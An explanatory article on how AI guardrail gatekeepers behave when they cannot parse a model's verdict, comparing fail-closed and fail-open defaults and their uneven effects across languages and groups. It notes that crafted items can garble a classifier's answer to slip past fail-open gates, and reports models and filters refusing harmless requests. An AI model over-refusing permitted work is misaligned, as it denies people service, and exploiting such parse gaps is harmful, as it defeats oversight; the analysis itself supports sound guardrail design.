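# How fail-safe defaults bias what AI gatekeepers let through

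## What a gatekeeper does when it cannot read the model's answer

A gatekeeper is a system that uses a language model's answer to decide whether an item gets through. The item may be an email, a job application, a conference submission, a prompt for another model, or a candidate text for training data. Keyword lists and small statistical classifiers have done this kind of sorting for decades, but a language model can do it by following a policy written in ordinary prose, which people without programming skills can edit. Makers of mail servers, agent frameworks and network gateways now ship ready-made gatekeepers.

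A language model answers in text, and a program must extract a verdict, accept or reject, before the system can act on it. Sometimes the program can't find a verdict because the model cuts its answer short, adds commentary or departs from the expected format. Engineers call this a parse failure. The system then falls back on a default, which in many gatekeepers is to reject the item. If some languages, formats or styles lead to unreadable answers more often than others, the people who write in them are rejected more often, whatever the merit of what they wrote.

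### One item, two answers

Programmers paste sensitive data such as live passwords and customer records into their prompts to AI coding agents. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that intercepts each prompt and has a second model, the classifier, check it before it reaches the agent's model.

The gatekeeper gives the classifier a 106-line policy file as its standing instruction, followed by the programmer's prompt as the material to classify. The file defines eight categories of sensitive content, sets out when to block, gives twelve worked examples, and requires the classifier to return exactly one JSON object and no other text. (JSON is a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks, so that programs can read it.) A parser, which is ordinary code, then looks in the classifier's answer for a field named "decision", which may hold ALLOW, BLOCK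 or REVIEW. REVIEW is for prompts whose sensitivity depends on context that the classifier lacks, so it is a deliberate abstention, unlike a garbled answer. The gatekeeper forwards or stops the prompt according to the value the parser finds.

Suppose a programmer asks how to sort a list of dates in Python. The classifier might answer:

```
{"decision": "ALLOW", "categories": []}
```

The parser reads ALLOW and the question goes through. But the same classifier, given the same question, might also write:

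```
{"decision": "ALLOW", "categories": []}
This is a general programming question with no sensitive data.
```

The judgement is the same and the added remark is true, but a strict JSON parser rejects the whole text because characters follow the closing bracket. The rule for parse failures then blocks the question. This example is invented, but a user reported a real case in *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a post on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI. The user said the software had rejected an answer containing the required approval, "valid": true, because of trailing characters on the answer's sixth line.

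How often a gatekeeper fails to read an answer depends on the parser as well as the model. When Park and colleagues tested their system on 927 prompts, the classifier returned valid JSON for 834 of them. They used a more forgiving extraction method for the other 93. The whole test produced 30 wrong verdicts, so malformed answers outnumbered errors by about three to one. If they had applied their strict rule to those 93 answers, they would have wrongly rejected every harmless prompt in that group.

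A parser that accepts almost any wording leaves fewer answers unreadable, but it may assign some of them a verdict the model never gave. One function in *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, part of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, looks for keywords and takes "yes" to mean that the content is unsafe. In the toolkit's fact-checking task, "yes" means the opposite, so the code has to invert the result.

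### Fail-safe defaults

A gatekeeper that gets no verdict can either reject the item, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. PolicyGuard fails closed when the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, the call to it returns an error, the answer does not parse, or the answer parses but contains a decision that is not on the list of allowed decisions. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a prompt that slips through exposes data irreversibly, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

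This reasoning rests on the much older principle of fail-safe defaults, which says that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to grant it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers, and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. They gave two reasons for it. The first is that designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer locked than open. The second is that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people, who notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to admit them, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

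If a bug wipes a file server's list of authorised users, nobody can open anything, the staff complain within the hour, and an administrator restores the list. If the server had kept a list of banned users instead, the same bug would have opened every file to everyone, and no one would have had reason to complain. Refusing access by default is plainly sound for permissions, because the right to open a file is on record, people who are wrongly refused know they have that right, and the refusal only delays them.

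The argument depends heavily on that complaint, though, and some gatekeepers are less likely to prompt one than others. A programmer whose harmless question PolicyGuard blocks will notice at once and can rephrase it. A job applicant who receives a standard rejection letter has no idea that a program failed because of a stray line of text, and someone whose web page a training-data filter drops receives no notice at all. The comparison of harms does not carry over unchanged either. A leaked password is hard to take back, but an applicant wrongly passed on to a human recruiter takes up only a few minutes of the recruiter's time. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

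### What shipped software does

Several products are documented as failing closed when they cannot read the model's answer. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library provides a single interface to many guard models (models trained to judge whether a text is harmful) and reports the verdict in a field named "valid". The wrapper for *PolyGuard*, which covers 17 languages, sets "valid" to False when it can read neither of the two harm judgements in the model's answer. The wrapper for *Kanana Safeguard*, a family of models trained mainly on Korean, does the same when it cannot parse a verdict token. The rule for *WildGuard* is stricter. When the model judges a request and a response together, a missing judgement on the response is enough for rejection. The developers' stated reason is that no response should ever pass silently as safe.

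All three wrappers set "valid" to False both when the model's answer is garbled and when the model finds a text harmful. They also attach a parse-failure flag that lets a programmer tell the two cases apart, but the gate works even if the programmer never checks it. A helper function that NVIDIA documents looks for the word "harmful" or "unharmful" in an answer and returns "harmful" if it finds neither, so its output does not distinguish a parsing failure from a finding of harm.

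Other software fails open. The mail server Stalwart can ask a language model to label each incoming message. Stalwart's *LLM classifier* documentation specifies an answer with a category, a confidence level and an explanation, separated by commas. The server ignores any answer whose category or confidence is not on its list of accepted labels. If the model writes "Here is my analysis:" before the category, the first field no longer matches, and the message goes on to the other spam filters without the model's label. This is less harsh on the sender than a rejection, but it still affects the spam score. By default, a confident finding of unsolicited mail adds 3.0 to the score and a confident finding of legitimate mail subtracts 3.0. When the server cannot read such an answer, spam scores three points lower than it otherwise would, and legitimate mail three points higher.

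Researchers make the same sort of choice when they test guard models. *CourtGuard* (2026) studies safety classifiers that can adopt new policies without retraining. For one of its baselines, the parser searched the model's output for a label and then for category codes. If the output was a long, educational analysis with no codes, the parser recorded the item as safe.

The term "fail-safe" is used inconsistently. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a default that treats a check that fails to execute as if it had found nothing, so the item proceeds. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", which is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe. The usage has a precedent in buildings, where a fail-safe door unlocks in a fire and a fail-secure door stays locked. The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" avoid the confusion.

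A gatekeeper's default can also change between versions. AISIX, a gateway that companies place between their applications and outside AI models, has a setting named "fail_open" that determines what happens to a request when a check cannot finish. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the setting was on by default before version 0.11.0 and is now off by default. After the upgrade, a gateway whose configuration file doesn't mention the setting blocks unchecked requests that it previously let through.

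### When the item itself breaks the check

A user's request to the file server has almost no effect on whether the list of authorised users can be read, but a gatekeeper's model reads the item it is judging, and that item affects the model's answer, including its format. The designers of these systems know this. PolicyGuard's policy file includes an instruction that the classifier must never follow instructions inside the programmer's prompt, which would be pointless if the prompt could not influence the classifier.

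Failing closed makes sense where the gatekeeper faces an adversary. A spammer who discovers a phrasing that garbles the classifier's answer can get past a gate that fails open, but a gate that fails closed will reject the message. However, it will also reject messages from people who garble the answer by accident, such as by writing in an unusual language or pasting in an odd table. Access control seldom has to weigh this harm, since an honest user there can hardly break the check by how they word a request.

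Some failures have nothing to do with the item being checked and affect whatever is passing through at the time. For example, the gateway software LiteLLM can send prompts to a security service run by Palo Alto Networks, which may be unavailable. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* documentation describes an option to block or allow prompts when this happens, with blocking as the default. OpenAI's example of a failed check, an invalid model name, is also unrelated to the item.

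One setting often controls both kinds of failure. API7 distinguishes a backend that does not answer from content that the gateway cannot read, but "fail_open" governs both, and an unreadable verdict from a custom script is treated as an outage. The gateway's metrics label the cause of each failure, so an operator can separate an outage from a policy decision. These labels can still mislead, because a timeout looks like a network problem but can also be caused by a very long item.

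An unreadable answer results from the combination of item, model and parser. Park and colleagues ran the same policy and the same 927 prompts through four models. Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid JSON every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 84.5% of the prompts. Changing the model can therefore shift the burden of unreadable answers from one group of writers to another, or remove it.

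### Three ways for a verdict to go missing

When an answer is unreadable, its verdict is missing from the data. Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. The table gives hypothetical rates of unreadable answers for items in two languages, split by the verdict the model would have given if its answer had been readable.

| Verdicts are missing | English, accept | English, reject | Korean, accept | Korean, reject |
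|---|---|---|---|---|
| completely at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| at random, given the language | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| not at random | 1% | 8% | 5% | 20% |

Verdicts are missing completely at random when every item is equally likely to lose its verdict, as when a network fault drops one call in fifty at random. Real outages rarely affect all items equally. An outage from 2 to 4 a.m. in Berlin in winter falls between 10 a.m. and noon in Seoul, so it probably affects a larger share of the day's items from Seoul than from Berlin.

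That outage belongs on the table's middle line, with the hour as the recorded feature instead of the language. Verdicts are missing at random, given what the operator has observed, when the risk of losing a verdict varies with recorded features of the item but, among items alike in those features, is unrelated to what the verdict would have been. The name is unfortunate, because the losses can be very uneven. In the example, Korean items go unread five times as often as English ones. But when verdicts are missing at random, the readable Korean answers are a fair guide to the unreadable ones. If the model accepted 70% of the Korean items whose answers the parser could read, it would have accepted about 70% of the rest, all of which a gatekeeper that fails closed has rejected.

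This inference fails on the bottom line, where the risk of an unreadable answer depends on the missing verdict itself, even among items in the same language. For example, a guard model may respond to a violent text with a lecture instead of a label, so that unreadable answers are concentrated among the items it would have rejected. The long, educational answers in *CourtGuard* may or may not be of this kind. Scoring them all as safe is reasonable only if the model gave them mostly in response to harmless items.

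Any default fills in every missing verdict with the same value. Failing closed records "reject" and failing open records "accept", for both the Korean cookery question and the stolen password. The number of wrong entries depends on which line of the table describes the system, and the gatekeeper's log isn't enough to determine that. The log can show that Korean answers fail more often than English ones, but not whether the failures among Korean items favour one verdict. Checking that requires the missing verdicts, which someone has to obtain another way, such as by having a person judge a sample of the items.

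## Which inputs produce unreadable answers, and how often

When Park and colleagues ran one policy through four models, the share of valid JSON ranged from 84.5% to 100%, but totals like these don't show why the rest was invalid. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, sorted such failures by cause. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps. The prompt for each step included a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each may hold, and an instruction to return only JSON. A validator checked every answer. If it found a fault, the model received the error message and had up to three more tries. Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

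| Fault in the answer | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The JSON is inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| A field breaks a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| An identifier does not fit the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The model returns the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose comes before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| A value is not on the list of allowed values | 8 | 0.7% |
| The JSON itself is malformed | 1 | 0.1% |

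Each failure counts once, and a fenced answer counts as a fence failure whatever else is wrong with it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the table mostly reflects that model's failures. It failed on 66.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5%. Yet Haiku 4.5 is also one of the two models that returned valid JSON every time in Park and colleagues' study, which used different prompts, schemas and parsers.

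### Code fences and quotation marks

A code fence is the pair of lines, each made of three backticks, that open and close a block of code in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Many chat models habitually put JSON inside a fence, and a strict parser fails at the first backtick. All 681 fenced failures in Verma's data came from Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 fenced every one of its 475 first attempts, although the prompt asked for JSON only. Because it fenced every answer, these failures don't favour one input over another. With a strict parser that failed closed, the gatekeeper would reject every input, and the operator would soon notice.

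After Verma stripped the fence, only 48.0% of the 681 answers passed. Nearly all the others also broke a length limit. The original error message had reported only that the JSON did not parse, because the parser stopped at the fence. How often answers broke the length limit did depend on the input. Verma found this fault in 51.0% of Haiku 4.5's fenced answers to general-knowledge questions and 71.2% of those to questions about company finances.

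An input can also break the answer directly, if the model copies part of it. Suppose a gatekeeper asks for a reason along with the verdict, and the item contains the phrase "send me the keys". The model might write:

```
{"decision": "BLOCK", "reason": "The writer asks "send me the keys" twice."}
```

JSON uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. The parser therefore treats the reason as ending after "asks" and can't parse the rest. The model should have put a backslash before each inner quotation mark.

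Code fences collide in the same way. A fence closes at the first line that contains only backticks and has at least as many as the opening line. If a model wraps a whole document in a three-backtick fence, and the document contains a code example fenced the same way, the line that should end the example ends the outer block instead. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how often this happens when models write Markdown documents. Across nine models, 38.0% of the answers in the main test had the right content but broken fences. The rate of broken fences was 95.5% when the prompt told the model to wrap its whole answer in a fence, and 8.1% among answers that obeyed an instruction not to.

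These prompts were designed to cause trouble, but Lee and Kang also gave 16 models 248 requests for Markdown documents from logs of real conversations. The models broke the fences in about 2% of their answers. The rate was 17.5% when the model wrapped its answer and 0.8% when it did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 95-line answer to a user's request for a four-slide presentation, and a standard extraction program recovered only lines 2 to 22.

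Lee and Kang studied document writing, so any lesson for gatekeepers is an inference. If a gatekeeper asks the model for only ALLOW or BLOCK, code fences in an item can't end up in the answer, but they can if it asks the model to quote the offending passage or return a cleaned-up version of the text. In that case, the items at risk would be those that contain code, such as a programmer's prompt or a tutorial that someone wants to use as training data.

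JSON seems to be safer than Markdown. All 16 models in *LatentMD* produced valid JSON at every depth of nesting. But that test varied the nesting of curly brackets, which have different opening and closing forms. It did not vary quotation marks, which look the same at both ends, as lines of backticks do. Verma's data contain only one case of malformed JSON, which suggests that recent models usually handle quotation marks correctly, although Verma did not choose questions to provoke the problem.

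### Values that break the schema

An answer can be valid JSON and still fail because of its contents. Verma's schema required every person, place or thing to have an identifier of 3 to 31 characters, starting with a lower-case letter and containing only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. One entity's name was a street address, and a GPT-5.6 model gave it the identifier 888_7th_avenue. This was faithful to the name, but the validator rejected it because it begins with a digit. The identifier building_888_7th_avenue would have passed, but the task included no rule for turning such a name into a valid identifier.

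The model interpreted the address correctly and the address was valid, but the pattern rejects names that begin with a number. It also rejects names in most of the world's writing systems, including Greek and Korean, and the Polish city name Łódź when spelled correctly. A model can avoid this by converting the name to plain Latin letters, but Verma used English questions, so the data don't show how often models fail to do so.

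For two GPT-5.6 models, Verma loosened the pattern to let identifiers begin with a digit. Street-address failures fell from four to none, but identifiers that were too long still failed. There were too few cases to estimate a rate, but the results show that one rule can cause two separate problems.

Length limits in a schema caused more failures than patterns did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 times under the original schema, 18 of them for length. Nine of those 18 answers had 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. Verma then checked the same stored answers against a schema with higher limits, and all 18 passed. A 400-character limit also allows far more content in Chinese than in German.

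Retries repaired most failures in this study, and 948 of the 973 runs eventually finished. They worked better on the model's habits than on faults tied to the content. Haiku 4.5 never used a code fence after its second try, but in all 24 of its unfinished runs, one field exceeded its length limit on every attempt. For most of those attempts, the error message had described the length problem only once, because the fence had hidden it before.

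Gatekeepers usually have simpler schemas than this, often just a verdict and a category. But if an item breaks a rule that no category on the designer's list covers, the model may invent a label that the software does not accept.

### Answers cut off at a length limit

Operators limit how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, an answer can contain. This controls costs and stops a model that would otherwise never finish. The program that divides text into tokens learns common fragments from a sample. If the sample contains little Burmese, the program splits Burmese into many small pieces, and a Burmese sentence can take several times as many tokens as its English translation.

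Suppose a gatekeeper limits answers to 150 tokens and prompts the model to quote the decisive sentence before giving its verdict. An English quotation might take 40 tokens, which leaves room for the verdict. If the same sentence in Burmese takes 160, the answer stops before the verdict. Putting the verdict first would help only if the parser accepts incomplete JSON, because the closing bracket would still be missing. A model that answers in English and quotes nothing avoids this problem, whatever the language of the item.

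Models that reason before answering reach a length limit sooner, because the reasoning counts towards it. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. They allowed 10,000 tokens for each yes-or-no answer. Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still exceeded the limit on some posts, and the researchers excluded those answers from their analysis. In a preliminary check described in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a length limit cut off 2 of 21 answers from a Qwen model and all 5 from a Gemma model.

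A model can also hit the limit because it gets stuck repeating itself. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, compared how often this happened in different languages. They gave seven models about 16,000 pairs of a social media post and an already fact-checked claim, and asked whether the claim was relevant to the post. They ran the pairs, which covered 20 languages, both in the original language and in English translation. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself 215 times on the originals and 5 times on the translations.

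Repetitions occurred on 1.3% of the originals and 0.03% of the translations, with the same model and instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence that an item's language can make an answer unreadable. But the larger Llama 3.1 70B showed no such effect, with no repetitions on the originals and two on the translations. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Replies in the wrong language

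Vykopal and colleagues expected every answer in English. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 70B answered 5,970 of the original post-claim pairs (about 37%) in another language. After the pairs were translated into English, it did so once. Llama 3.1 8B went from 4,556 such answers to none. The other five models almost always answered in English, even when the post and the claim were in another language, and none had more than seven failures under this prompt.

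Of the two Llama models, the larger had the most trouble with French, German and Serbo-Croatian, and the smaller with Polish, Czech and Dutch. The prompt mattered even more than the language. Telling the models to translate both texts into English before judging them reduced the number of wrong-language answers to 20 for the larger model and 11 for the smaller.

An answer in the wrong language can still be readable. Vykopal and colleagues print one from Llama 3.1 70B that reasons in French for four paragraphs and then ends with "Answer: No", the format the software required. If the model had written "Réponse : Non" instead, a parser that matches only the English words would have found no verdict. The researchers counted answers in the wrong language, not missing verdicts, so their figures only show how many answers were at risk of being unreadable.

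### Refusals and blocked requests

A model that screens for harmful material has to read it, and training makes many models refuse to deal with such material. The refusal is usually a polite paragraph with no verdict. In one of the fact-checking questions, about a conspiracy theory, Llama 3.1 8B only had to say whether two texts were related, but it answered, "I cannot generate content that promotes hate speech."

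The company that hosts the model may also run a separate filter, which can block a request before it reaches the model or block the answer before it is returned. The software then receives an error code instead of text. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), for example, Microsoft's Azure service responded to the question "How do I hunt down a human?" with error 400 and a note about its content policy. The study recorded this as a refusal, although the question never reached the model.

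Both kinds of failure are rare on ordinary material. Vykopal and colleagues reported five refusals. *MultiQ&A* (2025) put general test questions to an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and content filtering stopped 2,293 of about 2.26 million answers, or 0.1%. But rates can differ greatly between sources. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), several models labelled 6,675 prompts, and one of the models ran behind a provider's filter. The filter blocked 123 prompts, 115 of them from a single collection of 520 explicitly harmful requests. It blocked 22% of that collection and about 0.1% of everything else.

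If a gatekeeper screened for harm and failed closed, it would make few mistakes on that collection, since it ought to reject most of those prompts anyway. In their Bluesky study, Chou and colleagues similarly counted a post as breaking the rules when a provider's filter blocked it, because the filter and the moderation task had the same aim. This is sensible for threats, but the filter enforces the provider's rules, which may differ from Bluesky's. Someone who describes an assault they suffered might also set off the filter without being rude or threatening to anyone.

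Filters also block plainly harmless material. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions inside stories, a provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 14 attempts that received an answer, so the questions were well within its ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, made by the same company, did not have this problem. The form of the question also mattered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 questions in formal wording but accepted some of those in prose.

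Resending a blocked request sometimes works. After OpenAI's filter rejected four requests in the *Double counting* study, the researchers sent each one once more and got valid answers to all four. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a filter blocked several Anthropic models on a question about the lyrics of a Michael Jackson single, and often blocked them again on a retry. Blocks on that question and one other affected 21 attempts. Of these, 15 ended with a block and only 4 succeeded on a later run.

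A single item can also cause others to be rejected. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes requests that each contained up to 1,024 short encyclopedia texts. The filters of two Chinese providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected many of the larger requests, with error messages that didn't identify the text responsible. One paragraph was enough to block a whole request. If a gatekeeper checked items in batches to save money and failed closed, it could reject a thousand items because of one. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, blocking ten identical requests in a row after earlier letting the same prompt through twice.

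Models may refuse more often when a text mentions particular groups of people. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful English texts in inoffensive language. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in one dataset and 32.5% in another. The second dataset names ethnic, religious and other social groups far more often, and the study gives this as the likely reason, although the datasets may differ in other ways. Rewriting a text is a different task from judging it. If models also refuse to judge such texts more often, a gatekeeper that fails closed would more often reject people who write about their own religion or ethnic group, including those complaining of abuse.

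The language of a request can change the form of a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's refusals were ordinary sentences when the prompt was in English and error codes when it was in Chinese. A gatekeeper may treat error codes as outages and let the item through, but reject an item when it can't parse the answer. When the model refused, that gatekeeper would reject English text and accept Chinese text, even if the model refused both equally often.

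### Well-formed answers with nothing in them

Sometimes a model returns all the right fields but leaves them empty. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a test of eight models, with four styles of prompt, as judges of machine-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Each judge had to return JSON listing the errors in a comment and rating it as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

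Empty answers were rare overall, but common for one combination of model and prompt. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-235B to reason step by step, more than 60% of its Polish answers and more than 80% of its Dutch answers were empty. The problem disappeared with a different style of prompt. The empty answers were valid JSON, so counting parse failures would have missed all of them.

How a gatekeeper treats an empty answer depends on what its schema requires. PolicyGuard requires a decision from a fixed list, so it would block an item whose decision field was blank. But suppose another gatekeeper asks the model for a list of rule violations and accepts any item for which the list is empty. An empty list could then mean either that the model found no violations or that it failed to fill in the form. The gatekeeper would let the item through in both cases, even if it was designed to fail closed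 on every parsing error.

### Differences by model and task, and by language

The share of unreadable answers differs greatly between models, prompts and tasks, and these differences are well documented. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured them in *BERT-as-a-Judge* for 36 open-weight models on 15 sets of test questions. Each model had 2,048 tokens for its answer and had to end with the words "Final answer:" followed by its choice or result. A program then searched for that phrase. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the program didn't find it, for six of the models and four of the tests.

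| Model | ARC-Easy (easy multiple choice) | GPQA (hard multiple choice) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

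A larger model can give unreadable answers more often than a smaller one. Llama-3 70B gave a readable answer to every question in ARC-Easy, but its answers to 92.1% of the problems in MATH were unreadable, compared with 18.5% for the 8B version. The tables don't distinguish answers cut off by the token limit from complete answers that lacked the required phrase.

The comparison between the two multiple-choice tests is closest to a gatekeeper's situation, because the model only has to name a letter in both. OLMo-3 32B always named one on the easy questions but failed to on about half of the hard ones, probably because it reasoned for longer and reached the token limit more often. If gatekeepers behave the same way, they would more often fail to give a readable verdict on items that are hard to judge, such as a conference paper on an unusual topic, even though such items don't necessarily lack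 merit.

There is much less evidence on the effect of language. Katzy and colleagues found high rates of parse failure in particular settings. The small model gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts, and the otherwise nearly perfect Qwen3-VL-235B failed often on step-by-step prompts in Greek. But the researchers saw no clear pattern across languages and prompts, apart from a slightly higher failure rate outside English. Within a single language, the rate could vary by 15% from one prompt to another. They also translated the instructions and JSON field names along with the material, so their results can't separate the effect of an item's language from the effect of the prompt's language. Most gatekeepers use one set of instructions, often in English, for items in every language.

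Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also compared languages, using a multiple-choice test in 12 of them. Their phrase-searching program marked 89.8% of answers correctly in English and 86.4% in Vietnamese, the lowest figure. Wholesale failure in one language would have caused a much larger drop. However, these figures combine unreadable answers with other marking errors and average over many models, so a severe problem in one model could easily go unnoticed. The translation experiment by Vykopal and colleagues is better suited to the question because it held the model, the prompt and the content fixed. It found a large effect in two related models and very little in the other five.

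Even less is known about formats and styles of writing. In *EnigmaForge*, Claude Opus 5's refusals depended on wording, but they concern one model and one kind of puzzle. The closest evidence on dialect comes from verdicts that software could read. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it tested rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English, and their writers as less educated. Better parsing would not remove this bias. The paper compares only the scores the models gave, so it doesn't show whether dialect also affects how often they give none.

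## What the default does to acceptance and error rates

When a gatekeeper fails closed, an item gets through only if the parser can read the model's answer and the answer is to accept. A group's acceptance rate is therefore a product:

acceptance rate = (1 − unreadable rate) × acceptance rate among readable answers

This equation holds by definition, whatever causes the failures. If verdicts are missing at random within a group, the readable answers also show what share of all the group's items the model would have accepted. A group with 20% unreadable answers then loses a fifth of the acceptances it would otherwise have had.

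### Two groups of equal merit

The numbers in this example are invented. Group A submits 10,000 items and group B submits 1,000, and 60% of the items in each group are acceptable. When the parser can read the gatekeeper's answer, the gatekeeper accepts 90% of acceptable items and 10% of unacceptable ones in both groups. The parser can't read the answer for 2% of group A's items and 20% of group B's, and these rates are the same for acceptable and unacceptable items.

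Among readable answers, the acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, in both groups. Multiplying this rate by 0.98 and by 0.80 gives the two groups' overall rates in the table.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | 200 | 200 |
| Items accepted | 5,684 (56.8%) | 464 (46.4%) |
| Acceptable items accepted | 5,292 of 6,000 (88.2%) | 432 of 600 (72.0%) |
| Acceptable items lost to a wrong verdict | 588 | 48 |
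| Acceptable items lost to the default | 120 | 120 |
| Share of accepted items that are acceptable | 93.1% | 93.1% |

An operator who inspects the accepted items will find the same quality in both groups, because the default removes good and bad items in equal proportion. The overall unreadable rate won't cause alarm either. It is 3.6% (400 of 11,000), because most items come from group A. Yet the default causes 120 of the 168 wrongful rejections in group B.

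Even if the model judged every readable item correctly, 98% of acceptable items in group A would get through, compared with 80% in group B, a slightly wider gap than before.

Dividing B's acceptance rate by A's gives 0.82. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may investigate a hiring procedure if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. The invented gatekeeper would narrowly pass, but its ratio would fall below 0.8 if B's unreadable rate rose above 21.6%. The rule may not last, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding the guidelines behind it, as Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*.

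### When failure depends on merit

The figure of 72% for group B assumes that answers are unreadable equally often for acceptable and unacceptable items. If all 200 unreadable answers came from unacceptable items, 90% of the acceptable items would get through and the default would have done no harm, but if all 200 came from acceptable items, only 60% would get through. The unreadable rate is 20% in every case, so an operator needs other evidence, such as a random audit of rejected items, to know how much harm the default does.

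The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how PolicyGuard would perform under its own strict rule. Park and colleagues report that it wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts in the test, or 3.0%, but that figure relies on a lenient extraction method that recovered verdicts from 93 malformed answers. If malformed answers were spread evenly across the prompts, about 56 of them belonged to harmless ones. Blocking all 93 prompts would have raised false alarms to about 71, or 12.8% of harmless prompts, and stopped only about one more of the 13 sensitive prompts that PolicyGuard missed.

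### Which default costs less

A gatekeeper can fail by admitting something harmful or by rejecting something good. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls the chance of the first error "residual risk" and counts the second, along with delay, as "usability loss". The choice of default depends on which error does more total harm among the unreadable items.

Let q be the chance that an item with an unreadable answer is acceptable. Let L be the cost of losing an acceptable item, and M the cost of admitting an unacceptable one. Failing closed does harm only when the item was acceptable, so its average cost per unreadable item is q × L. Failing open does harm only when the item was unacceptable, so its average cost is (1 − q) × M. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

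q × L < (1 − q) × M, or equivalently M / L > q / (1 − q).

If 60% of the unreadable items are acceptable, admitting a bad item must cost more than 1.5 times as much as losing a good one. If 99% are acceptable, it must cost more than 99 times as much. (A third option is to have a person judge the item, which has a cost of its own.)

PolicyGuard justifies failing closed on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a blocked prompt is only an inconvenience, which is a claim about M / L. About 60% of its test prompts were harmless, so the break-even ratio is close to 1.5, assuming again that malformed answers are equally likely for harmless and sensitive prompts. At work, presumably far fewer than 40% of programmers' prompts contain secrets. If one prompt in a hundred were sensitive, a leak would have to be worse than 99 blocked questions to justify failing closed, which may well be true if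 the leak exposes the password to a customer database.

The relevant q is the share of acceptable items among those with unreadable answers, which may differ from the share among all items. The two are linked by a simple rule:

q / (1 − q) = (acceptable items ÷ unacceptable items) × (unreadable rate of acceptable items ÷ unreadable rate of unacceptable items)

Suppose 90% of items are acceptable. If acceptable and unacceptable items lead to garbled answers equally often, the break-even ratio is 9, meaning that failing closed does less harm overall only if a wrong acceptance is more than 9 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If unacceptable items lead to garbled answers ten times as often, the ratio falls to 0.9, and failing closed does less harm even when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Failures can be that uneven in practice. In *Code as a Weapon*, the provider's filter blocked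 one explicitly harmful collection of prompts far more often than the rest.

The consequences of errors also depend on who is using the system. *Output guardrails*, a design record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, accepts that some inappropriate messages may get past the chatbot's checks during a closed pilot. For live use, it calls for particular attention to false positives, because they would restrict what people can do with the chatbot.

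The break-even condition adds up losses without regard to who bears them. In the invented example, each group loses 120 acceptable items to the default, so the two losses count equally, although they make up 2% of A's acceptable items and 20% of B's. The operator also chooses the default, while a wrongful rejection mainly harms the person who sent the item. An operator who counts only the losses to the business may set L close to zero, which makes failing closed look better almost regardless of q.

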